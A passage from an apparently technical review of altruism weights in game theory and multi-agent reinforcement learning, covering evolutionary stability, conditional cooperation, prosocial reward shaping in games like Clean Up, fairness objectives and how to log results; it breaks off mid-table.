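A smaller weight does much better in Game A. An agent with α = 0.5 is willing to cooperate with a cooperator but defects against a defector, because 0.5 lies between the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3. The table gives an agent's material payoff when both players know each other's weights, assuming that two agents with α = 0.5 manage to cooperate.

| Own weight in Game A | Selfish partner | Partner with α = 0.5 | Partner with α = 0.7 |
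|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Agents with α = 0.5 can spread through a selfish population, since they lose nothing to selfish agents and gain from each other. Agents with α = 0.7 can then accumulate among them, because the two kinds earn the same. Selfish agents can return once agents with α = 0.7 make up over two thirds of the population.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulate selection of this sort. Agents inherit their weights, know each other's weights, play an equilibrium of the transformed game and reproduce in proportion to their material payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, cooperation evolves once R is above 4, even though selfish players would always defect. In games like Game A, they call agents whose weights fall in the middle range *conditional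 cooperators*. Their two thresholds for Game A, using the mixture formula, are 0.2 and 0.4, which convert to the same 1/4 and 2/3.

Game B has no such safe range. An agent with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperates with selfish partners and defects against altruists. Salahshour and Couzin call it a *conditional defector*. An agent with a weight above 2/3 cooperates with everybody. A selfish partner gets 10 against either of these agents and leaves it with 0, so no fixed weight makes an agent cooperate with its own kind and also keeps it safe from selfish partners.

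Altruism can also pay by changing how hard a partner works. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, find that the answer to their title depends on whether the players' actions are *strategic complements* or *substitutes*, meaning whether more effort by one makes the other want to do more or less. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a version of their game in which a player who puts in effort a_i receives

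a_i(κa_j + m − a_i)

With κ = 0.5 and m = 6, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. Here are the material payoffs when the players know each other's weights.

| Own weight | Selfish partner | Partner with α = 1/3 | Partner with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 16.74 | 18.37 |
| 1/3 | 16.07 | 16.88 | 18.72 |
| 1 | 15.43 | 16.20 | 18.00 |

An altruist with α = 1/3 gets slightly more from a selfish partner than another selfish agent would. It works harder than would be best for its own payoff if the partner's effort stayed fixed, but the partner responds by working harder too. The selfish partner gets even more, 16.74, but a rare altruist can still spread because most selfish agents meet each other and get 16. Full concern (α = 1) would give the highest joint welfare, but it doesn't last, because an agent with α = 1/3 gets 18.72 from a fully concerned partner, more than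 two fully concerned agents get from each other.

Alex Possajennikov proved that the only stable weight in this game is κ/(2 − κ), which is 1/3 here. If κ is −0.5, each player's effort hurts the other and the stable weight is −0.2. Selection then favours spite, even though two spiteful players get 5.63 each, less than the 5.76 each that two selfish players would get.

### If partners can't see the weight

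These results rely on partners knowing the altruist's weight and responding to it. *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 1997) finds that when individuals are matched at random and evolution selects them by how well their actions perform, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. In Games A and B, that means everyone defects.

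This limits what agents do more than what they want. Agents with α = 0.5 could survive in Game A as long as they expected defection and therefore defected, but they would then be indistinguishable from selfish agents. The limit also depends on random matching. If agents with α = 0.7 are rare but meet their own kind with probability σ, they get 8σ on average, so they do at least as well as selfish agents in Game A when σ is at least 1/2, which is the value for full siblings.

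Later work by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya is more encouraging about what happens when preferences are visible. If evolution can produce any kind of preference, a stable population can't be wasteful, because mutants could copy the residents' behaviour towards residents while doing something better with each other. This is known as the *secret handshake*. In a population that always defects in Game A, such mutants would get 4 from residents and 8 from each other.

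DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents that always take the same action. Such an agent doesn't respond to its partner's weight, so putting weight on its payoff brings no reward. In the effort game with κ = 0.5, an altruist with α = 1/3 gets 15.89 from a partner that always chooses the selfish equilibrium effort of 4, less than the 16 a selfish agent would get. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that once such agents are possible, altruistic weights can still persist but are no longer uniquely stable. If working out a best response lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, only the fixed selfish action is stable.

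Altruism can recover if agents face many different games and are penalised for each separate action they learn. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, an agent can either learn a separate action for each of two games or apply one weight to both. When helpful and harmful externalities of equal strength were equally common, the population settled on a positive weight. A penalty of 0.0015 for each separate action was enough to produce this result, but that is 150 times the penalty of 0.00001 for the ability to optimise. The researchers acknowledge that this gap may look unrealistically large. They suggest that artificial agents trained together could acquire altruistic or spiteful weights for similar reasons, since training often favours simple rules.

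### Choosing the weight on an agent's behalf

A person who sends an agent to play for them selects how it weights payoffs, much as evolution does, but can think ahead. In *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance*, Dubey and Tauman (2017) let each player in a prisoner's dilemma choose a selfish computer program, an altruistic one that counts only the other player's payoff, or one that weights both payoffs equally. The equal-weight program never does worse than the altruistic one. If neither player uses the altruistic program, the equal-weight program never does worse than the selfish one either.

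Equal concern works so well because of the payoffs: T = −1, R = −3, P = −5 and S = −12. Cooperating with a defector lowers joint welfare from −10 to −13, so even an agent with α = 1 refuses to do it. In Game A, cooperating with a defector would raise joint welfare from 8 to 10, so a defector could exploit an equal-weight program, and someone choosing a program would do better with α = 0.5. Dubey and Tauman also assume that the game between any two programs has only one equilibrium, which the programs reach. But two equal-weight programs have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their owners need some reason to expect the better one.

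Whether others can see the chosen weight matters here too. In *Two-stage N-person Prisoner's Dilemma with Social Preferences* (Takanashi and Yokoo, 2019), players first choose how much to care about one another and then decide whether to cooperate. Suppose there are four players, and cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 but gives everyone, including that player, 0.6. A player cooperates if it puts more than 0.4 of its total weight on others, and is indifferent at 0.4. If the choices are visible, everyone can choose 0.4 and cooperate, expecting everyone to defect if anyone chooses a different weight. If the choices are hidden, nobody can respond to them, and only two of the four cooperate in equilibrium.

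Those two put as much weight as they can on the two defectors, who earn more than they do. This makes sense because players in Takanashi and Yokoo's game receive the utility they have chosen, much as a firm that buys shares in a more profitable one receives part of its profits. The same choice wouldn't make sense for an owner who sets an agent's weight but receives only the agent's material payoff.

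Delegation can also help people who would like to cooperate but don't trust each other. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people choose AI agents to play for them and see each other's choice. When conditional cooperators are too rare to trust one another, some of them choose a "moral" agent that is bound to cooperate, which persuades other conditional cooperators to cooperate with them. But in Game A, this commitment brings 8 from each partner who reciprocates and 0 from each who doesn't, so it beats mutual defection only if more than half of partners reciprocate. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes behavioural experiments in which delegating to an agent increased cooperation, apparently because people couldn't change course mid-game in response to others.

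### Letting the weight depend on the partner

Instead of looking for one weight that suits every partner, a designer can make the weight respond to who the partner is. Levine's formula does this. If a_i is player i's own altruism coefficient and a_j is what the player believes the other's to be, player i's weight on the other's payoff is

(a_i + λa_j)/(1 + λ)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the partner's disposition matters. The weight is fixed when λ = 0 and is the average of the two coefficients when λ = 1.

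Take an agent with a_i = 0.7 and λ = 1. Its weight is 0.35 towards a selfish partner and 0.7 towards an equal. In Game A, it therefore defects against a selfish defector and gets 4 instead of 0. With an equal it cooperates whatever it expects the other to do, which is an improvement on a fixed weight of 0.5, since two agents with that weight still need some trust. (The selfish partner here doesn't follow Levine's formula itself. If it did, it would have a weight of 0.35 on the altruist, and mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium.)

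The same agent can still be exploited in Game B, where any weight above 1/4 makes it cooperate with a defector. It would need a λ above 1.8 to be safe from selfish partners there and still cooperate with equals. Levine's model doesn't allow this, because it assumes that people's own dispositions count for at least as much as their partners'. A designer can drop that assumption and set λ = 2, which lowers the weight on a selfish partner to 0.23.

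Levine added λ because a fixed weight couldn't explain both the demands and the rejections in the ultimatum game. In the last round of the experiments he analysed, 28% of proposers demanded about $5 of the $10, 52% about $6, and 20% about $7 or more. Responders rejected roughly a third of the highest demands. If weights were fixed, the group that demanded $6 would need a weight of −3/7 to explain these rejections, but people that spiteful would have demanded $7 themselves.

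With λ = 0.45, a coefficient of only −0.22 is enough for the middle group. A demand for $7 reveals a spiteful proposer with a coefficient of about −0.9, which lowers the responder's weight on that proposer's payoff to −0.43. So fairly mild people can reject harsh demands without making such demands themselves.

| Share of people | Coefficient | Weight on an average partner | Weight on a spiteful partner |
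|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.9 | −0.69 | −0.90 |
| 52% | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| 28% | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

Levine's estimates imply that most people are at least slightly spiteful towards strangers, which is hard to believe. Under these estimates, only an altruist who knows that the partner is also an altruist has a weight above 1/4, the minimum for mutual cooperation in Game A.

The model fits some other data surprisingly well. In the game where players take turns to grab a growing pot or pass it on, people's choices cost them an average of 1.5 cents per game compared with their best choices under the model, or 14.5 cents if they are assumed to be selfish. In public goods experiments, players contributed nothing when contributing required a coefficient above 1, and 7% of their tokens when it required 0.38. When it required 0.17 or 0.06, they contributed 29% and 24%, close to the 28%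 of players who are altruists in the model.

However, the ultimatum data are compatible with a range of values for λ, and with the chosen values the model also has equilibria in which everyone demands $7 or everyone demands $8.

### Kind people and kind acts

Levine's players care whether their partner is a nice person, whereas in Matthew Rabin's 1993 model the weight depends on how well the partner is treating the player. As Levine describes it, a player compares its payoff with a "fair" amount, a weighted average of the best and worst efficient payoffs the partner could have given it. The weight on the partner's payoff is positive if the player gets more than the fair amount and negative if it gets less.

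Suppose the fair amount is halfway between the best and the worst, and each unit above or below it changes the weight by 0.25. (Rabin's own multiplier is more complicated.) In Game A, a cooperator could get 8 or 0, so 4 is fair. A cooperator who gets 8 has a weight of 1 and keeps cooperating. A defector could get 10 or 4, so 7 is fair, and one who gets 4 has a weight of −0.75 and keeps defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. The same is true in Game B, where the weights are 0.75 and −1, so this rule protects against exploitation there, which a fixed weight can't do. But when both players defect, their weights are negative, so each wants the other to get less.

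Charness and Rabin's 2002 model is simpler to use. The weight depends on which player is ahead, and drops by a fixed amount if the other player has misbehaved. For example, an agent might start with a mixture weight of 0.42 and subtract 0.3 after misbehaviour. Its α would then fall from 0.72 to 0.14, so in both games it would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. But the designer has to specify what counts as misbehaviour, and in an unfamiliar game that may be as hard as labelling the cooperative action.

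Some evidence suggests that people respond to acts as well as to character. Levine discusses a one-shot public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which players could harm others but couldn't react to what others had done. If 20% of people were as spiteful as Levine's estimates suggest, many players should have done harm, but very few did. He takes this to suggest that retaliation isn't just a response to learning that someone is spiteful.

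### Agents that learn to respond to behaviour

A learning agent rarely sees its partner's coefficient, so it has to respond to what the partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer built agents that do this in games with many steps. They trained each agent to play in two ways, one that maximises the players' total reward (α = 1) and one that maximises the agent's own (α = 0). The agent starts with the first and keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. When the estimate passes a limit, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel the gain, then cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer also designed a version that monitors only its own rewards, for games in which it can't see its partner's actions.

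How strongly an agent must respond to keep a learning partner honest has a neat answer in the repeated donation game, where helping costs c and gives the other player b. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe a strategy by two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defects. If r = p − q, each extra act of cooperation costs the partner c and earns it br in return. A selfish partner therefore learns to cooperate more if

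r > c/b

An altruism weight must exceed this same ratio in the donation game. A selfish learner facing an agent with r = 0.5 has the same incentive to cooperate as it would if its own α were 0.5. An unconditional cooperator has r = 0, so it gives its partner no incentive to reciprocate, however high its own α is.

Reciprocity can also arise without anybody designing it. Wolfe and Plotkin set c to half of b and simulate 2,500 selfish learners who start with random strategies. Each repeatedly adjusts its p and q in the direction that most increases its own average payoff. They all end up defecting if they learn at the same speed, but if their speeds differ enough, the population approaches *generous tit-for-tat*, which always rewards cooperation and forgives about half of defections.

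In both cases, the learners soon stop forgiving defections. The outcome then depends on how many of them still reward cooperation. Slow learners haven't yet stopped doing so, and when there are enough of them, the others learn that cooperating gives them a higher payoff. These agents end up cooperating almost all the time without putting any weight on others' payoffs.

### What conditioning costs

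A conditional agent can misjudge its partner. Suppose two agents with a_i = 0.7 and λ = 1 meet in Game A, and one mistakes the other for a selfish agent. The mistaken agent's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and it now cooperates only if it thinks the other is more than 70% likely to cooperate. Underestimating the other's coefficient by just 0.07 is enough to make its cooperation depend on trust. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.7 avoids this problem because its weight doesn't depend on its estimate of its partner.

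Errors can also start feuds. If two agents play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations that ends only with another accident. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas, two such agents cooperate only half the time in the long run, even if each errs in just one round out of a thousand. Two generous tit-for-tat players with the same error rate cooperate 99.8% of the time when c is half of b. They have r = c/b, so they are as forgiving as possible without making defection profitable. Reciprocators lose much less cooperation to errors if they forgive, but how much they should forgive depends on the game's costs and benefits.

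A partner may also fake a kind disposition. If everyone in Game A cooperates with partners who seem altruistic, a selfish agent that looks altruistic gets 10 from each of them instead of 8. Faking still yields a higher payoff as fakers multiply, since a real altruist gets 0 from a faker and two fakers get 4 from each other. Unless the disguise reduces the faker's payoff by at least 2 per game, faking will eventually make the signal worthless. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents can learn each other's weights over repeated play, but acknowledge that players often have good reason to deceive. Conditioning on a partner's acts is safer in this respect, because an agent that pretends to be cooperative by cooperating does what its partner wants, although it can still defect in the last round or when the stakes are unusually high.

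A conditional agent's α depends on its partner. With a_i = 0.7 and λ = 1, an agent puts a weight of 0.7 on an equally altruistic partner, 0.35 on a selfish one and −0.1 on one as spiteful as the worst fifth of Levine's population. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 puts more weight on the selfish partner and less on the equally altruistic one, so neither agent is more cooperative with every partner. Comparing them requires a curve that gives each agent's weight for every kind of partner, or an assumption about which partners they are likely to meet.

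## Training reinforcement learners with a weight on others' rewards

The players in the previous sections knew the game and chose best replies. A reinforcement learner does not know at first how its actions affect itself or others, so it has to discover by trial and error that helping others raises its effective payoff. Researchers mostly study this in *sequential social dilemmas*, many-step games in which selfish behaviour benefits each agent but leaves the group worse off.

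### What the weight changes

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training with an altruism weight, often called *prosocial reward shaping*, repeats four steps:

1. Each agent observes its surroundings and picks an action using its current policy.
2. The environment changes and gives each agent its own material reward.
3. The training program adds α times the sum of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own.
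4. Each agent adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step. In the game Clean Up, agents earn 1 for each apple they eat and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples grow only if the river is clean enough. If an agent puts a weight of α = 0.5 on others' rewards and its cleaning lets them eat four extra apples, it gets a reward of 2. But that reward arrives many steps later, mixed in with rewards for apples that would have grown anyway.

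In the fourth step, each agent usually treats the others as part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that this is correct while the others keep their policies fixed, but not when all the agents are learning at once. Training therefore doesn't reliably find an equilibrium of the transformed game, even if a good one exists.

Prosocial shaping is easy to confuse with *potential-based shaping*, which programmers use to speed up learning. The programmer gives every state s a score Φ(s), higher for more promising states, and adds

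F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each state's score is added once on arrival and subtracted once on departure. If the final state has a score of 0, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent did. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that the game's Nash equilibria are the same with and without such bonuses. They also prove that any bonus of a different form can change the equilibria of some game.

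If Game A is a one-step episode, a potential-based bonus adds the same number to all four of a player's payoffs, so defecting is still better by 2 against a cooperator and by 4 against a defector. A weight of 0.5 on the other player's payoff makes cooperating better by 2 against a cooperator. In Clean Up, a potential-based bonus could help a selfish agent find the river sooner, but it can't give the agent a reason to clean. The bonus can still affect which of several existing equilibria the learners reach.

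### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer showed why making a single agent prosocial can raise that agent's own long-run reward. In their stag hunt, two players each get h if both hunt and m if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets g and the forager gets c. The payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g.

Each player hunts if it thinks the other will hunt with a high enough probability. With w as the weight on the partner in the mixture formula, the threshold is

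p* = [(m − g) − w(c − g)]/(h + m − g − c)

A higher w lowers the threshold because the player gives more weight to the partner's payoff, which rises from g to h if the player joins the partner's hunt. With h = 2, m = c = 1 and g = −1, a selfish player hunts if p is above 2/3, while a player with w = 0.5 (α = 1) hunts if p is above 1/3.

Suppose Ann and Bob each start with an estimate of 0.6 for the probability that the other will hunt, and after every round each moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards what the other just did. If both are selfish, both forage, their estimates fall, and they keep foraging forever, getting 1 each per round. If Ann has w = 0.5 and Bob is still selfish, she hunts. Bob forages for two rounds, but his estimate rises to 0.64 and then 0.676, which is above his threshold. Ann's estimate has fallen to 0.486, which is still high enough for her to hunt, so they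 both hunt from the third round on. Compared with foraging, Ann loses 4 over the first two rounds and gains 1 in every later round, so she is ahead from the seventh round on.

This depends on Bob learning quickly enough. If his estimate rose much more slowly, Ann would give up before he joined her, and if he never adapted, her early losses would bring no later gain.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained agents with w = 0 or 0.5. In the two-player game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. Results in larger groups depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all of them would hunt. When all five played with each other, one prosocial agent made little difference. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit, coordination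 was poor even when all five were prosocial. This makes sense because an agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own payoff and helps nobody.

One prosocial agent also helped in a grid game where picking a young plant gives 1 to the picker and picking a mature one gives 2 to both players. Agents moving at random often pick mature plants by accident, so they can discover that waiting is worthwhile. One prosocial agent helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, because the weight on others' rewards can only encourage cooperation if the agents happen to cooperate during training. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, which usually runs into it alone early in training and learns to stay away.

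### Estimating the weight by training

Peysakhovich and Lerer tried only two weights. Willis and colleagues (2025) search for the largest retained share that still produces full cooperation in games too complicated for the linear program they use on small ones. They first train selfish agents, starting with one and adding players until the group is complete. They then lower the retained share in stages and continue training the same agents. They start from selfish policies because, if agents that have learned to exploit each other still end up cooperating, the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky start.

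At each stage, the agents train for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each agent has its own neural network, so they can learn different roles. The researchers repeat everything with five random seeds. They find the share with the highest average total reward, then choose the largest share whose average isn't statistically worse.

Clean Up and Commons Harvest each have seven agents. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left in the patch, and they never grow back once a patch is empty. The table gives the average total reward, with retained shares converted to α.

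| α | Retained share | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues conclude that the self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The lowest weights that passed their test are therefore α = 0.4 in Commons Harvest and α = 0.5 in Clean Up.

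The jump between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest is large and convincing. The difference between the two games is much less certain. In Clean Up, α = 0.4 failed because its p-value of 0.06 fell below the researchers' cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, it would have passed in both games.

"Full cooperation" here means the best result that training achieved, which may fall well short of the best possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent trained alone collected more than seven cooperative agents did together. Even with α = 1, all seven would have received more if one had used the solo agent's policy and the other six had stood in an empty corner.

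The weight needed also depends on how the agents start. Willis and colleagues trained a second set of agents that knew how to harvest or clean but had never met another player. These agents reached good outcomes at the estimated weight and, more slowly, at a slightly lower one, but selfish agents did not. Similarly, in Game A a weight of 1/4 sustains cooperation, but agents that start by defecting need a weight of 2/3.

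### A dilemma that wasn't one

Under the same procedure, giving agents a stake in each other's rewards slightly lowered the total reward in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red one gives 1 to the eater, a green one gives 2 shared equally among all five, and a blue one gives 3 shared among the four who didn't eat it. The result is strange because red looks like the selfish choice, since the eater gets 1 from it and only 0.4 from green.

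Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms therefore causes the others to eat more green ones later, and it gets a share of the reward from those. Willis and colleagues found that this makes green the better choice even for a purely selfish agent. Agents that started training in the full group did not learn this because the reward came so much later. Agents that started alone learned it easily, since an agent on its own gets the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom.

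To check whether a game is a real dilemma, the researchers mix cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and record what each kind earns. In Commons Harvest, each extra cooperator raised the total, but any one agent earned more by switching to the selfish policy. In Externality Mushrooms, agents generally did better by cooperating, and the total was highest with one defector. The agents trained in the full group did poorly because they failed to learn, so improving their results did not require an altruism weight. A designer who sees selfish agents doing badly should run this check before choosing α.

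### Noise, idleness and the full-time cleaner

A higher weight makes cooperation more attractive but also makes learning harder. Suppose seven agents' rewards are independent and have equal variance, and each agent has little effect on the other six. At α = 0.4, the variance of an agent's training reward is about twice that of its own reward. At α = 1 it is seven times as large, and nearly all of the extra variance is unrelated to the agent's actions.

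With a full team reward, an agent also receives the same reward whether it or a teammate does the work. Du and colleagues say that agents that can't tell what they contributed may become complacent, which researchers call the *lazy agent* problem. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is why their second set of agents did best at the self-interest level rather than with a team reward. An agent whose reward depends more on its own apples gets a clearer signal about which of its actions worked.

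Some problems appear only in individual runs. When the retained share in Clean Up became very low, training became unstable for one of the five seeds. In a recording from another part of the experiment, three selfish agents cleaned at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when apples stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time and never ate an apple.

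How the designer implements the weight determines whether that is a problem. If each of seven agents kept a 0.25 share of its reward and split the rest equally among the others, the cleaner would receive an eighth of every apple anyone else ate. Seven altruists with α = 0.5 would have the same incentives, but their cleaner's material payoff would be zero.

### Combining altruism with fairness

A designer who doesn't want one agent to do all the work can make the weight depend on who has more. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, train agents to maximise

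[aG_i^ρ + (1 − a)G_j^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here G_i and G_j are the two agents' own total rewards from the current step onwards, a is the weight on the agent's own total, and a lower ρ means more concern for equality. Using totals matters because two agents rarely eat an apple at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would make one of them look deprived almost all the time.

When both totals are positive, an extra unit for the other agent is worth

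[(1 − a)/a] × (G_i/G_j)^(1 − ρ)

times as much as an extra unit for oneself, which makes this expression the agent's α. Wei and colleagues chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 for Clean Up. With equal totals, α is 2.3, so each agent cares more about the other than about itself. If the other has four times as much, α falls to 0.77. It never becomes negative, so unlike an inequity-averse agent, this one won't sacrifice its own reward to bring the other down.

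They trained pairs of agents on a harder version of Clean Up in which half of cleaning attempts fail, and they ran each method ten times.

| What each agent maximises | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

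When agents were trained on the average reward (equal concern, or α = 1), one agent did all the cleaning in every run while the other ate nearly all the apples. Training on the average reward produced little more than half as much as training on the combined objective.

The combined agents also put more than twice as much weight on each other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fairness. Wei and colleagues therefore varied the two parameters separately. More altruism led to more cleaning, although at the most altruistic setting both the work and the rewards became very unequal. More concern for equality hardly changed the amount of cleaning but spread it more evenly. In Commons Harvest, more altruism stopped two agents from overharvesting. Among five agents, more concern for equality made little difference except at an extreme setting, where it only partly solved the problem.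 The main comparison in that game used only one random seed, so it is weaker evidence.

### Agents that have to guess others' rewards

All these methods give each agent the others' rewards as numbers, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere, for example among self-driving cars from different manufacturers. Mohamed and colleagues train agents that instead estimate others' rewards by applying a model of their own reward, as described earlier. Each agent either adds these estimates to its reward or uses them to decide how strongly to reinforce each action.

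Their simplest test is Escape Room. In the five-agent version, an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever, and if at least three agents pull at once, each agent at the door gets 10. The best total is 17, from three agents pulling and two leaving. An agent whose pull would open the door for two others should pull if α is at least 0.05. But one agent pulling alone can't open the door, so nobody pulling is an equilibrium at every weight. Selfish agents earned a total of about 0. When agents had to estimate the others' rewards, benevolent agents, which value the average of the others' outcomes, reached 15.7, and inequity-averse agents reached 17. Both kinds reached 17 when they saw the true rewards.

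The table gives results for five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest, averaged over eight seeds.

| Concern for others | Others' rewards | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: worst-off agent | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolence | Observed | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence | Estimated | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
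| Inequity aversion | Observed | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

Estimates of others' rewards are clearly good enough to produce cooperation in Clean Up. The inequity-averse rows don't clearly show that estimates are ever better than true rewards, because only the agents with estimates had a *look-ahead*, which credits another agent with what it is likely to earn next. Without it, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for both. Adding the look-ahead doubled the inequity-averse agents' total in Clean Up, so its absence probably explains the lower total of the agents with true rewards.

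How the agents used the estimates also affected the worst-off agent. The benevolent agents in the table used them to adjust how strongly they reinforced actions. Agents that instead added the same kind of estimate to their reward produced 1,512 in Clean Up and left the poorest agent with nothing, much like agents that saw the true rewards.

Estimating rewards was hardest in Commons Harvest. Agents there can fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50, while eating an apple earns only 1, so the beam penalty has the most influence on what the reward model learns. The model also relied on image features that hadn't been trained to recognise rewards. The very negative totals in the table come from inequity-averse agents firing at each other.

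When agents could see only a small window around themselves, the reward estimates stayed accurate, but the look-ahead failed because it estimated another agent's prospects from an unfamiliar part of the map. With this limited view, inequity-averse agents that used the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up, whether they had estimated or true rewards. Those with true rewards and no look-ahead collected 573 apples.

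Mohamed and colleagues also made two of the five agents in Clean Up value apples twice as much as the others. An agent that judges others by its own rewards can't detect this difference. But agents that saw the true rewards didn't give those two more apples either, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm such misjudgements can do.

### Who pays

In the Clean Up table, the group of five agents with the highest total, 1,530, also divided the labour most unequally. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimates had a total 12% lower, but their two poorest did only 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. Their worst-off agent earned almost as much as the average.

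In every episode of Escape Room, some agents must take a loss by filling the lever role, and without further help the same three always did. To add inequity aversion, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated earnings over past episodes and made further gains count for less to agents that had been ahead. The five agents then shared the lever role in all eight runs. The worst-off agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

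The agents lost the rest because they took turns at random. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time. If five agents do this independently, there is an 18% chance that exactly three pull, which matches how often it happened. Giving them a shared record of true earnings made little difference, because they needed a way to agree on whose turn it was.

### What to log

A designer should log each agent's material return, not its shaped reward, and average it separately for each agent over many episodes. In Escape Room, a single episode looks the same whether the group takes turns or always exploits the same three members.

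The log should also include the return of the worst-off agent and each agent's share of the work that requires giving up reward, because the total doesn't show who does badly. It should list these figures separately for each seed, since an average can hide one collapsed run. Measures that reward equality also need caution, because an equal outcome isn't evidence that the agents care about each other. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues' highest score on a measure combining total and equality came from agents that ignored each other and only had their own rewards rescaled. The worst-off agent in that group also did better than the worst-off agent in any other group.

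Most of the results above come from agents playing with the partners they trained with, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would treat strangers. An agent that became a full-time cleaner in a group of eaters would be useless in a group of seven full-time cleaners, however high its α during training. To prepare agents for new partners, Du and colleagues recommend exposing them to diverse behaviour during training. To test agents, a designer can pair those from different runs and add some partners that always defect and some that never adapt. The designer should log the agent's return and its partners' returns separately for each kind of partner, because an average over all partners can hide exploitation by one kind.

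## Building populations with different or learned weights

Agents trained as a group usually all have the same weight, but a designer may want the weights to differ. Some jobs, such as cleaning the river in Clean Up, need only a few agents, and identical agents have no obvious way to decide which of them will do the work. An agent that has only met partners like itself may also do badly with unfamiliar ones. And if a group is meant to represent people, its members should vary as people do.

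### Agents with a target angle

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in which each agent has a target for how reward should be split between itself and the others. The *reward angle* is the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if it gets nothing. The agent maximises

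own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

where w sets the strength of the penalty.

A 45° target is closer to inequity aversion than to an altruist's equal concern for others. Suppose an agent with that target gets 1 while the others average 2. The reward angle is 63°, so the agent is penalized, and its effective payoff would rise if the others' average fell to 1. An altruist with a linear weight would never want that. The penalty also doesn't depend on scale, since it is zero whether everyone gets 1 or 10. And an agent with a 90° target still counts its own reward in full in the first term. For these reasons, the tangent of the target angle doesn't give α.

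In each episode, five agents from the population played either Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a game like Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In each uniform population, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, and there were four populations for each target. In the mixed populations, targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. There were 16 populations at each average. Equality in the table is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one earns everything.

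| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
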